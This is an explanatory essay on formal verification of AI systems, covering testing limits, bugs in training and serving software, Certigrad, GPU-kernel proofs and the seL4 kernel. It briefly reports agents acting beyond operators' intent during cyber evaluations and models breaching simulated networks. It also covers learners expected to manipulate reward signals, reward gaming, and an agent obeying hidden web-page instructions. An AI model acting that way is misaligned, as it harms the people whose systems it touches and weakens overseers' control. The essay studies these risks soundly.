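# Formal verification of learning agents: what has been proved, and whether it matters more as AI grows more powerful

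## What formal verification is, and why its value might rise with capability

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program, a chip or a controller, meets a stated requirement. Engineers first write a specification, which states in mathematics exactly what the system must or must not do. They then prove that the system meets the specification in every case their assumptions allow, usually with software that checks each step. Unlike an ordinary program, which stays fixed during this process, a learning agent changes how it chooses actions in response to data, so a proof about how it behaves today may no longer hold after its next update.

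*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a research agenda whose first version dates from January 2015, argues that provable safety properties (guarantees that certain bad events never happen) will become more valuable as AI systems become more powerful. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the agenda. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, makes the same argument with more reservations.

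### The form of the theorem

In the agenda's notation, a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For example, suppose a program returns the absolute value of a whole number stored in 32 bits, which can be anything from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and ψ requires that the result is never negative. The proof has two cases. If the input x is zero or more, the program returns x, and ψ holds. If x is negative, the program returns −x, which is positive as long as it fits into 32 bits. It fits for every negative number except the lowest. Negating that one gives 2,147,483,648, which is one too large, and on most processors the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648.

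So the proof fails for one input. The engineer can repair the program, or can write the exception into φ and prove the weaker theorem that the result is never negative if x is not −2,147,483,648. That theorem covers the other 4,294,967,295 inputs without anyone running the program. But the program still mishandles the excluded input, so whoever calls it must avoid passing that value.

As Russell and colleagues point out, a verified system can still do harm in two ways: φ may be false in the real world, as above, or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement, from a standard AI textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container and has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. The robot meets ψ perfectly by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor.

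The two failures can also combine. Suppose a controller must keep a tank filled to a mark, on the assumption that the tank does not leak. If the tank leaks, the controller keeps pumping and floods the building while still meeting its requirement, ψ. Nobody would have noticed the flaw in ψ if the tank had not leaked.

Engineers use "validity" for the question of whether a system that meets its specification also does what people want. They contrast verification ("Did I build the system right?") with validity ("Did I build the right system?"). No proof settles the second question, because proving that ψ leads to good outcomes would require a separate mathematical definition of a good outcome. Russell and colleagues note that no such definition exists for notions like "beneficial". They add that, for software in general, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

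A proof also depends on a trusted base that its readers seldom see: everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean, including the program that checks the proof, the mathematical model of the hardware and the specification itself. Kumar (2019), in the workshop slides *Verification / Security / Containment*, gives an example close to AI, a "box" around an AI system that only answers questions, in this toy version by splitting a number into its two prime factors. A random character determines whether the box prints an answer and gives the AI no reward, or erases the answer and gives a reward if it was right. The AI therefore never gains from an answer that a person reads. A compiler that had itself been proved correct carried this specification down to the machine code of an ordinary processor, and the final theorem is about that machine code.

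The specification is only a few lines long, but it shows both weak points. A comment in it puts the chance of erasure at 50% if the random character is uniformly distributed. That condition is part of φ, and no proof about the code can make a random source fair. The condition for the reward is only that the two factors multiply to the given number. Unless the step that reads the answer rejects it, the pair "1 and the number itself" also earns the reward, although it factorises nothing. Even with a flawless proof, the machine code would have the same loophole.

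Kumar then described a demonstration on a processor with its own proof of correctness, which removed the human-written code, the compiler, the loader and the processor design from the trusted base. The trusted base still included the tool that turns a circuit description into a physical configuration, the external memory, and the formal requirements, the last of which must be trusted however deep the proof goes.

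### Proof compared with testing

The usual alternative is to run the system many times and count failures. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers draw n independent runs from the same mix of uses. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion.

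Statisticians can also use a test set to forecast risk in deployments too large to test in advance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query draws out a bad behaviour, then extrapolates the upper tail of those probabilities to the larger deployment. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested this kind of forecast on 7,725 queries (309 queries in 25 paraphrases each). It estimated F from 30% of them, used the rest to represent deployment, and found the forecasts reliable at different thresholds.

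All of this assumes that future inputs will resemble current ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* covers growth in the number of queries but not changes in their kind, which an adversary would introduce. In the absolute-value program, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of hitting the one failing input, so the testers would almost certainly report no failures, and their bound would be true. But anyone who wanted the program to return a negative number could simply enter that input.

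Something similar happened with FFmpeg, a library that handles video in most browsers and phones. According to Anthropic, as reported by PiunikaWeb (2026), the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview supplied patches for a flaw that had been in the library for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Treating those runs as independent trials, which is generous, gives a bound below one failure per million, but that bound would not have protected anyone.

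Unlike a proof, a test runs the real system on real hardware, so it can expose a false φ or a badly chosen ψ that the proof takes as given. In the vacuum cleaner example, an afternoon of testing would have exposed the problem.

### The argument of 2015

The passage on long-term verification is a single paragraph, nearly word for word the same in the agenda and in the longer survey. It contains four premises:

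1. Verified low-level software and hardware remove large classes of bugs from AI systems.
2. Guarantees about components extend to whole systems, even very large ones.
3. Techniques exist, or researchers can find them, for learning agents and for high-level properties.
4. The value of such guarantees rises as systems become more powerful and more critical to safety.

Russell and colleagues could support their opening premise with finished work, including an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and with examples of the kind of flaw that verification might prevent. Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two security holes that had recently alarmed the software industry, were in low-level code that a better-protected platform could have defended. They did not claim that such platforms would remove every hole, since a proof's guarantees depend on its assumptions.

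Guarantees about parts extend to the whole when their theorems fit together. For example, if a position sensor's error is proved to stay below a metre, and the planner's proof assumes that bound, then the sensor's guarantee ψ satisfies the planner's assumption φ, and the pair has a joint guarantee. The authors hoped to do the same for agents with separate modules for prediction, goals, learning and choice of action, but conceded that the field lacked the formal "algebra" to describe and compare such designs. They claimed only that large systems can have guarantees if the theory of combining them is well understood.

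The premise about learning agents was the weakest in 2015, partly because the known guarantees required so many examples. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule errs in at most a fraction ε of cases. The testing bound above is a guarantee of this type for one fixed system, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 3/10,000. A learner, however, picks its rule from a huge set H of candidates, and the textbook bound for a finite set requires (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, even if the chosen rule makes no mistake on any of them. For a network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers, ln|H| is about 22 million, so the same ε and δ require some 74 billion examples. Russell and colleagues called the necessary sample sizes prohibitive and observed that most such bounds hold only in somewhat unrealistic settings, for instance where every example comes independently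 from an unchanging source. They wrote that much remained to be done before anyone could be highly confident that a learning agent would learn to meet its design criteria in realistic contexts.

The fourth premise concerns demand for guarantees about powerful learning agents, while the other three concern supply. These guarantees might become very valuable yet remain impossible to obtain.

### Why the value might rise with power

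The 2015 texts give little detail on why proof should become more valuable as AI grows more powerful, and the claim could be based on at least three different reasons.

Higher stakes are the plainest reason that proof might matter more as AI grows more capable. If the damage from one failure grows a hundredfold, the failure rate must fall a hundredfold to keep the expected damage constant, and by the 3/n rule the number of clean test runs must also grow a hundredfold. The length of a proof does not depend on what the system controls. But high stakes raise the value of every precaution, including slow deployment and human supervision. They favour proof in particular only where the tolerable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing.

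A more capable system is also given more kinds of task, and many more of each. If one query in 100,000 triggers a bad behaviour, a test set of 10,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of containing such a query, while a million uses will contain about ten. A theorem covers every case within φ, but this generality also makes φ hard to write. Russell and colleagues regard this as perhaps the main difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI, because a programmer can rely on a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas a robot's designer knows only part of its surroundings. They suggest proving that the system acts correctly given the information it has, which avoids modelling the world but leaves out the case where that information is wrong.

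Search is another reason verification might matter more as systems become more capable. Attackers look for the rare input that makes a system fail, and a capable system may come across it while pursuing its own task. Proof has a clear advantage over testing here, because test statistics assume random sampling, which search violates, while a theorem about all inputs still holds. Of these reasons, this one gained the most evidence in 2026.

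Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The two newest models then exceeded that trend. The trend estimate relies on a handful of long tasks, and the simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders.

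AISI's next range addressed part of that objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, describes a network with much stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The newest model's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also lists many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was off because it clashed with the test set-up, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start. The result is good evidence about unwatched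 networks of this size, but much weaker evidence about a bank with a security team.

Breaking into a network is also a different skill from finding unknown flaws in a program, which is the skill a proof about software would counter. The security company Irregular tests something closer to this second skill, using real software and hardware with no planted flaws, although some of its challenges allow the use of a flaw that is already public. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for the model on hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top tier. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about its own model, Mythos Preview, saying it can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when a user directs it to. The oldest flaw it had found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

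That is a developer's account of its own product, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the objections to it. Sceptics have pointed out, for example, that a rival model, GPT-5.5, matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This gives some reason to doubt the publicity, but it also strengthens the case for verification, because more attackers will have a model that is good at finding flaws if several companies can build one. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects freely downloadable models with abilities comparable to the Astra models during 2027.

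The searcher may also be the system under test. In 2026, AI agents acted against real systems during cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) counts this among several incidents across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended.

Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that, in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems from seven teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The January 2015 version of the agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), left open whether AI would make security harder or easier overall, but leaned towards the defenders on cryptographic grounds. Inexpensive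 searches might remove so many flaws from ordinary software that proofs add little. However, while the contest's organisers knew that 16 planted flaws had been missed, the owner of a real program doesn't know how many remain, and an attacker needs only one. A proof that no flaw of a given class remains would end the search for that class. AI has also begun to write such proofs, which makes them less expensive to produce.

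### The authors' reservations

As systems become more powerful, a wrong specification can do more harm, even as a right one becomes more valuable. A vacuum cleaner with a bad goal wastes electricity, but Russell and colleagues say that failures of validity could do correspondingly more damage in more powerful and autonomous systems. They also expect very capable learners to try to manipulate their reward signals, which amounts to searching for the gap between ψ and what people meant. The consideration that favours proof over testing therefore also works against any proof whose requirement is slightly wrong. It is an open question whether anyone can write down a ψ for harms as broad as injury to people, and systems that rewrite themselves raise a separate logical difficulty.

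Two further doubts appear only in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The first is that verification may be best in the long run but prohibitively expensive, when it matters, for the teams closest to building a superintelligence. The second is that engineering methods and standards may give more confidence in large, complex AI systems than formal proof does. In that case, the survey suggests studying which bugs are most dangerous. Its candidates include bugs that lie dormant in ordinary testing, such as integer overflow, and bugs that vanish when someone tries to observe them. One of its proposed remedies is for programming languages to halt with an error on overflow by default. This would have caught the fault in the absolute-value program without any proof, but the program would have stopped running.

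How far a given proof supports the argument of 2015 therefore depends on the answers to some specific questions:

- What exactly is ψ, and how close does it come to what the system's users want?
- By what method did the researchers prove it, and does the proof concern the running system or only a model of it?
- How much labour and computing did the proof take, and what did it cost in performance?
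- What do φ and the trusted base contain, and how likely are they to hold in use?
- Which failures does the theorem leave out, and do those become more or less serious as the system grows more capable?

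## Bugs in the software that trains and runs AI models

The 2015 argument opens with the claim that verifying low-level software removes large classes of bugs. Such bugs are often hard to notice in AI systems, because a faulty training program usually still produces a model, and a model can perform poorly for many other reasons, such as noisy data or badly chosen settings. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, point out that developers blame these other causes so routinely that coding errors can persist indefinitely. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checking tool that caught all 11 silent bugs its developers had collected from the issue pages of two libraries for training large models. It also found 3 new silent bugs in the latest stable releases, which NVIDIA confirmed.

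### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. People picked the best of four continuations, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and the language model then learned by trial and error to earn a high reward. For a passage x and a continuation y, the reward was

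R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gives it. When β is positive, the second term penalises the model for drifting from natural language, which is needed because gibberish can also score well. In a similar experiment without the penalty, one output began "These These These sound flowed instantly".

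Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally the result would have been incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The published account is brief, and the outcome fits a double negation: reversing the whole of R turns the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text, and reversing the penalty once more makes it a penalty again. In effect the model maximised

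−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

which rewards fluent text with the lowest possible score. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

The program never crashed. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run that had gone wrong, just as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

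### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software that runs finished models. The bugs overlapped in August and early September 2025 and made Claude's answers worse.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. Separately, a misconfiguration on 25 August made servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally give a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai characters in the reply.

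The remaining fault involved XLA, the Google compiler that translates models into instructions for TPUs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one from the most probable. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but XLA could convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4003, the 16-bit format rounds both to the same value, because its steps in this range are about 0.002, while a 32-bit operation ranks the second token higher. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree, and sometimes that token was dropped. Anthropic's engineers had seen the most probable token being dropped in December 2024 and added a workaround for the setting in which the model should always choose it.

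In late August 2025 the company rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in "approximate top-k", a fast operation that finds the k most probable tokens. The operation is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable of those tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors, and the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The company confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic. It switched to an exact operation, which is slightly slower.

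Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not change a test score. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. User complaints led to the investigation.

Google's own tests had not caught the compiler bug either. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat et al., 2026) reports that XLA's test suite has nearly 200,000 distinct cases and that silent errors still escape it. There are too many combinations of operations, data layouts and memory settings to list, and some errors appear only late in a long training run. Google has therefore added randomly generated programs, checks on operations taken from real workloads, and AI agents that search for bugs and draft repairs. These methods have led to fixes for more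 than 142 bugs, and 103 further findings are under review. But they are still tests and can miss errors. For instance, the checks on real workloads compare each alternative setting with the compiler's default, so they would miss an error that affects both equally.

### Random tests of a proved compiler

The best evidence that proof can remove a class of bugs comes from compilers for the C programming language. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with a single correct meaning (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

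One of these compilers was CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but only outside the proof. Six were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. One of them affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's code evaluated it as false. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on one instruction, which holds a 16-bit number and so cannot store anything below −32,768. CompCert generated the instruction with −44,432, and the next tool in the chain rejected it.

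Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six CPU-years and found no bugs in its optimising passes, where the other compilers had many of theirs. This is strong evidence, because they had designed Csmith mainly to stress those passes. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to the bugs found there. However, Csmith's random programs contained no floating-point numbers, and machine learning consists mostly of floating-point arithmetic.

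### Certigrad: a proof about training

Selsam and colleagues applied the same idea to a training program. Training repeatedly computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its error, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Their system, Certigrad, handles models that include random steps, so it can only estimate the gradient. Its main theorem is

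E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)],

where g describes the model and its cost, θ stands for its parameters, X contains all the values computed in one run, and bprop is the program that estimates the gradient. E means the average over the random steps. Any single estimate may be off, but on average the program gives the true gradient.

Their motivating example is also a sign error. A programmer needs the average of the logarithm of the standard normal density at x, where x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of x² is μ² + σ², so the answer is −½(μ² + σ² + log 2π). If the programmer writes −μ² instead of μ², the program still runs, and the only symptom is disappointing training curves.

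The researchers wrote the program and its proof together in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. In a small example from their paper, a programmer needs the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the claim that this is correct to the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which cannot be proved for all x because it is true only when x is 0. The right-hand side is the correct derivative. For Certigrad itself, they began with a placeholder that always returned zero and used the failed steps of the proof to work out what code to write. They then wrote a faster version that reuses intermediate results, and proved it equivalent to the simple one. Although the new code was short, they found two errors in it while working on the proof.

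The theorem assumes, among other things, that the relevant derivatives and integrals exist. The researchers discovered several of these assumptions only while working on the proof, and wrote a procedure that checks whether a given model satisfies them. They also assumed standard mathematical results instead of proving them. This requires care, because even a harmless-looking rule such as x/x = 1 for every x, including zero, is enough to prove that 0 = 1.

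Two further gaps separate the theorem from the running program. The proof uses real numbers with infinite precision, while the program uses floating-point numbers. The program also relies on Eigen, an external library that the researchers did not verify, for its matrix calculations. In a test with a small image model on two processor cores, Certigrad took only 7% longer than TensorFlow, a standard system, for each pass through the data. Much of that speed therefore came from code outside the proof. The XLA bug was in the corresponding layer of Anthropic's system.

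### Proofs about GPU kernels

Researchers have recently begun to verify this software. Most of the heavy computation in AI is done by kernels, small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU). In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta, which they describe as the first tool to prove that two GPU kernels compute the same result. *TensorRight* (2025) works at a higher level, verifying the rules a compiler uses to replace one group of operations with another.

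In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) have AI agents write Lean proofs that a GPU kernel matches a simple reference program. They give an example of a bug that tests can easily miss. A group of threads loads part of a matrix into shared memory, multiplies it, and then loads the next part over it. If the programmer forgets the instruction that makes the threads wait for one another, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. On a particular GPU the reads may always finish in time, so every test passes, but the proof fails and identifies the two threads that collide. The researchers also tried LARK on ten kernels chosen at random from popular open-source software for serving language models. It verified nine and found a new bug of this type in the tenth.

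The agents do not have to be trustworthy, because Lean checks their proofs and human experts decide in advance how to model the GPU and translate kernels into Lean. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) criticises an earlier system, ProofWright, for letting a language model do the translation, because the proof might then be about a different program from the original.

Zhang and colleagues also assume exact arithmetic and leave rounding errors to testing. A proof in exact arithmetic can treat two formulas as identical even though rounding makes their results differ. In the 16-bit format that Claude used, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 2 once gives 258. LARK's model of the GPU also has unlimited memory, so its theorem does not rule out a kernel writing beyond its allocated memory. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct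 and Safe* addresses floating-point arithmetic directly.

### Which faults a proof would have excluded

Whether a proof would have caught the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the requirement being proved. For each fault, the table gives one requirement that would have ruled it out and a plausible one that would not have. Anthropic described the routing and stray-character faults only in general terms, so those rows are partly conjecture.

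| Fault | Requirement that excludes it | Requirement that lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward | The reorganised code computes the same reward as the old code | The program estimates the gradient of its objective correctly |
| Misrouted requests | Every short request goes to a server configured for short requests | Every request reaches a working server |
| Stray characters | Optimised and plain code give the same probabilities in every configuration that operators can set | They give the same probabilities in the intended configuration |
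| Mismatched precision | The top token survives whatever precision the compiler chooses | The top token survives in exact arithmetic |
| Faulty top-k | The result always includes the most probable token | The result includes at least 95% of the k most probable tokens |

Certigrad's theorem would not have caught the reversed reward, because it holds for any objective, including the wrong one. But the bug came from reorganising code that had worked, so requiring a proof that the old and new versions were equivalent would have caught it, without anyone having to define good writing. A simple test would probably have caught it too, by checking that continuations people preferred earned a higher reward than the ones they rejected.

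Even a full proof of the compiler might not have ruled out the precision mismatch. Anthropic concluded that XLA was behaving as intended, since a default setting allows the extra precision. The mistake was in the token-selection code, which assumed that all operations used the same precision. To rule out the bug, a proof would have had to cover both programs and the assumption that connected them.

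For top-k, a result that misses only the top token out of 40 still includes 97.5% of them, so it meets the 95% requirement. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), there is no universal test of correctness for silent bugs, because the right result depends on the operation, its inputs and the context. Someone has to write a suitable requirement for each operation.

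Even if a training program meets all its requirements, the model may still learn the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. But the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn. They did not attribute this mismatch to a coding error, and a proof that the program computed R correctly would not have revealed it. Such a proof also would not show how the trained network behaves on a new input, which requires a proof about the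 network itself.

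## The seL4 kernel: a proof about an operating system

Training programs, model servers and AI agents all run on an operating system, whose core is called the kernel. (It is unrelated to the GPU kernels above.) The kernel controls which program runs next, which memory it can use and which other programs it can exchange messages with. It runs in a privileged mode of the processor with unlimited access to the hardware, while other programs get only the access the kernel grants them. An intruder who takes over the kernel therefore gets access to everything on the machine, including the memory of every other program, while one who takes over a web browser gets only what the kernel lets the browser reach.

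Mainstream kernels still have flaws of this kind. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that AI code review found new bugs in macOS and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. One remedy is to make the kernel smaller. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in privileged mode and runs the rest, such as device drivers, as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) estimates that a conventional kernel is about a thousand times larger than a microkernel. But he adds that several commercial microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities, so small size is not enough to make a kernel secure.

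Heiser's group, at the Australian research institute NICTA, built a microkernel called seL4 and proved it correct. On 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the group removed the last "sorry", the word that marks a gap in an Isabelle proof. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the verified kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language.

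### From the specification to the C code

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail in the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how. When the kernel has to pick the next program, for example, it may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. The executable specification settles such choices. Here, it takes the highest priority first and lets programs of equal priority take turns. The researchers generated this specification automatically from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. The third level is the C code, which they wrote by hand for speed and translated into Isabelle using a precise model of what C programs mean.

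Refinement proofs connect the levels. Let R be a relation that holds between a detailed state s and an abstract state σ when they describe the same situation. The researchers showed that whenever R holds between s and σ, and the detailed version can move from s to s′, the abstract version can move from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. The abstract version therefore allows every behaviour of the detailed version.

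Suppose a video player and a text editor are ready to run, and a mail program is waiting for a message. The C code picks the player because it has the highest priority. The abstract specification allows the kernel to pick the player, the editor or neither, so it allows this choice. If the code didn't check that a queued program is still ready, it might pick the mail program. The abstract specification doesn't allow that, so the proof would fail at that step. This part of the abstract specification alone would also allow a kernel that never ran anything, but the executable specification rules that out.

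The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one. If the assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and never fails because of a buffer overflow or a malformed request. The proof does not restrict the programs that run above the kernel. In the model they can make any request at any time, so the theorem covers both faulty and malicious programs.

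Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, statements that are true before and after every request. Some are simple, such as the rule that no two objects in the kernel's memory overlap. Others justify shortcuts in the code. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing in the system still refers to the old contents. Searching everywhere would be slow, so the kernel keeps a family tree of capabilities, the tokens that give a program the right to use an object. If the capability for the block has no children in the tree, the block is safe to reuse. The kernel can check this with one comparison, but proving that the comparison is enough took a chain of invariants.

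Explicit invariants may be useful even to people who never write a proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs in open-source libraries. The model found 11 when it reviewed the source code alone, and 20 when researchers also gave it the invariant that each bug violated. That was a strong hint, since an ordinary reviewer would not know which invariant the code violated.

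### Two programs and one memory right

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification lets one program interfere with another. The group therefore proved security properties of the specification, which also hold for the C code because of the refinement proof. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves upper bounds on what a program can write and on how its rights can change.

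Suppose program A has a private page of memory a, program B has a private page b, and a third page m connects them. A may write to m, while B may only read it. Let W(A) be the set of pages A may write to, here a and m. Leaving aside the kernel's own records, the integrity theorem says that if A is running and memory changes from s to s′, then for every page x

s(x) ≠ s′(x) implies x ∈ W(A).

If the pages a, m and b start out holding 5, 0 and 9, A can change them to 5, 7 and 9 but not to 5, 0 and 8, whatever system calls it makes. The researchers also needed the bound on rights, because without it A could first get the kernel to add b to W(A) and then change b.

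Now B runs, reads the 7 in m and copies it to b, so the pages hold 5, 7 and 7. This is consistent with the theorem, because B may write to its own page. A has changed b, but only because B copied the value. If m holds a web page with hidden instructions and B is an AI agent that follows them, the kernel won't stop B as long as it stays within its access rights.

Confidentiality limits what A can learn. If two runs are identical except that b holds 9 in one and 8 in the other, A must see the same thing in both, as long as no right lets information pass from B to A. B could still learn the contents of a, because A could copy them into m. NICTA (2013) presented this as the first such theorem for the code of a general-purpose kernel. The theorem doesn't cover timing, and it requires the system to turn off both direct memory access by devices and the delivery of device interrupts.

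The 2009 proof covered the C code but assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. That was a large assumption, given that Yang and colleagues found bugs in every C compiler they tested. A later tool chain removes this assumption. Heiser explains on his blog, microkerneldude, that the tools convert both the C code and the compiled program into a common language that represents their control flow. Automated provers then check that the two match. According to *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, this check works on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. The automated provers are more complex than Isabelle's small core and offer somewhat less assurance.

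### Labour, bugs and the cost of changes

According to Klein and colleagues, designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. Trustworthy Systems puts the total at about 25 person-years. A 2009 post on the Secure Coding mailing list repeats NICTA's description of six people working for five years. It also gives 7,500 lines of verified C, which matches the kernel's full 8,700 lines minus about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof leaves out.

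The whole proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. The group expected a second kernel of this kind to take 8 person-years including the proof, compared with an estimated 4 for ordinary development without one. Comparisons with the cost of conventional security certification are less reliable. Klein and colleagues used a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, which gives $87 million for seL4, while Trustworthy Systems uses $1,000 per line, which gives $8.7 million. Heiser (2009) put the cost of the seL4 project at $6 million, below both figures.

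Performance suffered little. seL4 took 224 processor cycles to send a message between programs, the operation that matters most in a microkernel. A related kernel with hand-written assembly code took 206. seL4's fast message-sending code was not yet part of the proof in 2009, but most of the verified configurations now include it. In the 1970s, a similar project at UCLA simplified its kernel to make it provable, which slowed it about tenfold.

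Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were trivial. The interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, for instance, but in one place the code checked for zero. Many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Heiser also counted roughly 150 bugs in the design and 150 in the specification, so the mathematical description was about as error-prone as the program. The proof exposed errors by requiring the specification, design and code to agree, so it could have missed an error that appeared consistently in all three.

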